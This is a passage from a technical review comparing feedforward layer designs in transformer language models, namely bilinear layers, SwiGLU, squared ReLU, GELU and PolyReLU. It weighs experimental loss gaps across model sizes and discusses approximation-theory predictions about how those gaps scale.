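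At 30 billion parameters, squared ReLU's training loss is 0.015 nats higher than SwiGLU's, about the same gap as for bilinear layers in the T5 and TinyStories experiments. NVIDIA still uses squared ReLU in Nemotron-3, so a gap of this size evidently doesn't rule out a layer for a large production model, at least if the layer has other advantages, such as running slightly faster.

Whether the gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU would grow in the same way depends on why squared ReLU falls behind. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) separates two features of these layers. One is the function applied to the gate. The other is whether a unit multiplies two different projections of the input, as in bilinear and SwiGLU layers, or multiplies one projection by itself, as in squared ReLU.

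They calculate how many units a layer needs to compute xᵀBx exactly for a given symmetric matrix B, ignoring the ReLU. If B has n₊ positive and n₋ negative eigenvalues, a layer of squares needs n₊ + n₋ units, because each squared projection supplies one eigenvalue. A bilinear layer needs only the larger of n₊ and n₋, because a product of two different projections is a difference of two squares, as in the negation feature described earlier, and can supply a positive and a negative eigenvalue together. For example, x₁² − x₂² takes two squares but only one product, while x₁² + x₂² takes two units of either kind.

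A unit with two projections also has 50% more weights. With the same number of weights, it is more efficient only if more than a third of the eigenvalues have the less common sign. Computations like the negation feature, which has one large eigenvalue of each sign, therefore benefit.

Bilinear layers multiply two different projections, as SwiGLU does. They should therefore keep up with SwiGLU if that is why it pulls ahead of squared ReLU, but they might fall behind if the reason is Swish. Nobody has tested this at scale. Arefin and colleagues find an advantage for two projections in some trained gated layers with matched budgets, but their theorems concern what a layer can represent, not how well it learns language. Adding a bilinear layer to Loshchilov and Ginsburg's six models would help distinguish the two explanations.

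### Other comparisons across sizes

Ge (2026), in *ParGLU*, reports the opposite ranking in a small mixture-of-experts model. With 75 million parameters and about 1.07 billion training tokens, squared ReLU had a validation loss of 3.048 and SwiGLU had 3.064. But Ge used only one seed for this comparison, and it gave the worst of three SwiGLU runs. The other two ended at 3.049 and 3.038, so squared ReLU's loss is only 0.002 lower than SwiGLU's average. That difference is much too small to count against the trend in the larger models.

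Ge's main experiment is more useful as a warning about what "scale" means. It compares SwiGLU with a layer that splits its weights between SwiGLU and squared ReLU. Averaged over three seeds at each size, the mixed layer's loss was 0.004 nats higher than SwiGLU's at 30 million parameters, but 0.020 lower at 75 million and 0.025 lower at 152 million.

But the number of parameters may not be the cause. Ge also trained two model shapes with about 48 million parameters each, and the mixed layer was 0.019 nats better in the shape with wider experts but no better in the one with a larger d_model. These were single runs, and at 75 million parameters the mixed layer's advantage varied from 0.004 to 0.040 nats across seeds, so the difference between the shapes could be noise. If it is real, whether the gap for bilinear layers grows or shrinks could depend on how the models get bigger.

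Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) report less encouraging evidence for bilinear layers in *Polynomial Composition Activations*. They trained decoder-only models with 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, with the same number of weights in all the feedforward layers.

| Feedforward layer | Training loss | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 2.19 | 3.22 |
| GELU | 2.20 | 3.24 |
| ReLU | 2.21 | 3.26 |
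| PolyReLU | 2.17 | 3.18 |

In the larger model, SwiGLU leads GELU by only about 0.01 nats in training loss, or 0.006 nats calculated from validation perplexity, compared with 0.043 to 0.057 nats in the full T5 runs. If a bilinear layer trailed SwiGLU by 0.01 nats in the larger model, it would be no better than GELU.

This is the best reason to doubt that bilinear layers keep their lead over GELU in modern language models. It isn't conclusive, because Zhuo and colleagues report one result per layer, and their models differ from T5 in training task and data as well as size. Because they round their losses, the lead in training loss could also be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02. But no experiment has compared bilinear layers with GELU in a decoder-only model trained on ordinary text, so the large lead in T5 is the only direct evidence, and it may not hold there.

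Zhuo and colleagues propose PolyReLU, a layer with no gate that passes each hidden unit through a cubic polynomial of max(0, z) with learned coefficients. Squared ReLU is a special case. PolyReLU had a lower loss than SwiGLU at all four sizes they tried, from 110 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They show the smaller models only as points on a graph, so it is hard to tell whether the difference changes with size. They also used the same learning rate throughout, which probably suits some sizes better than others. The result suggests that a layer can benefit from quadratic terms without multiplying two projections, but PolyReLU keeps a ReLU, so it provides little evidence about dropping the activation altogether.

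### Does theory predict a growing gap?

According to Queiruga's theory, gated layers should improve faster than ungated ones as models grow. In a layer with one input between 0 and 1, n evenly spaced ReLUs divide that interval into pieces of width h = 1/n. An ungated layer's straight pieces can match a smooth curve at both ends but not its curvature in between, so the error is proportional to h². A ReGLU layer's quadratic pieces can also match the curvature, so its error is proportional to h³. The number of parameters P is proportional to n, so the error falls as P⁻² for the ReLU layer and P⁻³ for the ReGLU layer.

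A bilinear layer has no ReLUs to divide the line into pieces, so it computes a single quadratic at any width. Queiruga's test curve is 1/(1 + cos²(πx)) for x between −1 and 1, and the best single quadratic fits it with a root-mean-square error of about 0.17. Widening a bilinear layer can't reduce the error below that, so the theory's faster rate doesn't apply to bilinear layers. Taken literally, the theory predicts that bilinear layers fall further behind ReGLU as width increases.

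The prediction is much weaker for a transformer, whose layers have hundreds of inputs and outputs. With a d_model of 768, an arbitrary quadratic function from 768 inputs to 768 outputs has about 227 million coefficients. A parameter-matched bilinear layer has 4.7 million weights, so it can represent only a small fraction of these functions, and extra width adds new ones. The ratio of coefficients to weights rises from 48 at this size to about 512 at a d_model of 8,192, so larger models are further from the point where extra width stops adding new quadratic functions.

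A bilinear layer can compute only quadratic functions of its input, however wide it is. Zhuo and colleagues cite a classical result that networks with polynomial activations can't approximate every continuous function, and note that purely polynomial networks tend to do poorly in practice. But a transformer with bilinear layers isn't purely polynomial if it keeps softmax attention and normalization, and each extra layer raises the polynomial degree the model can reach. If the quadratic limit matters, it should matter most in wide, shallow models.

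Queiruga's own measurements suggest that the difference in rates fades as the number of inputs grows.

| Problem | Inputs | Exponent, ungated | Exponent, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test curve | 1 | −2.13 | −3.08 |
| Product of two sines | 2 | −0.91 | −1.55 |
| Airfoil noise | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Queiruga expects the exponents to shrink roughly in proportion as the number of inputs grows. With 768 independent inputs, they would be about −0.003 and −0.004, and a thousandfold increase in parameters would reduce the error by 1.8% for an ungated layer and 2.7% for a gated one. Language probably varies along far fewer than 768 independent directions, so the real difference between the layers could be larger, but it is probably still much smaller than in the one-dimensional case.

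The theory also fits the language-model results poorly. Squared ReLU is piecewise quadratic, so the same argument gives it a rate of P⁻³, and the theory can't explain why SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU grew in Loshchilov and Ginsburg's models. The theory also implies that ReGLU should beat a bilinear layer, but it did worse in two of the three full-length T5 comparisons.
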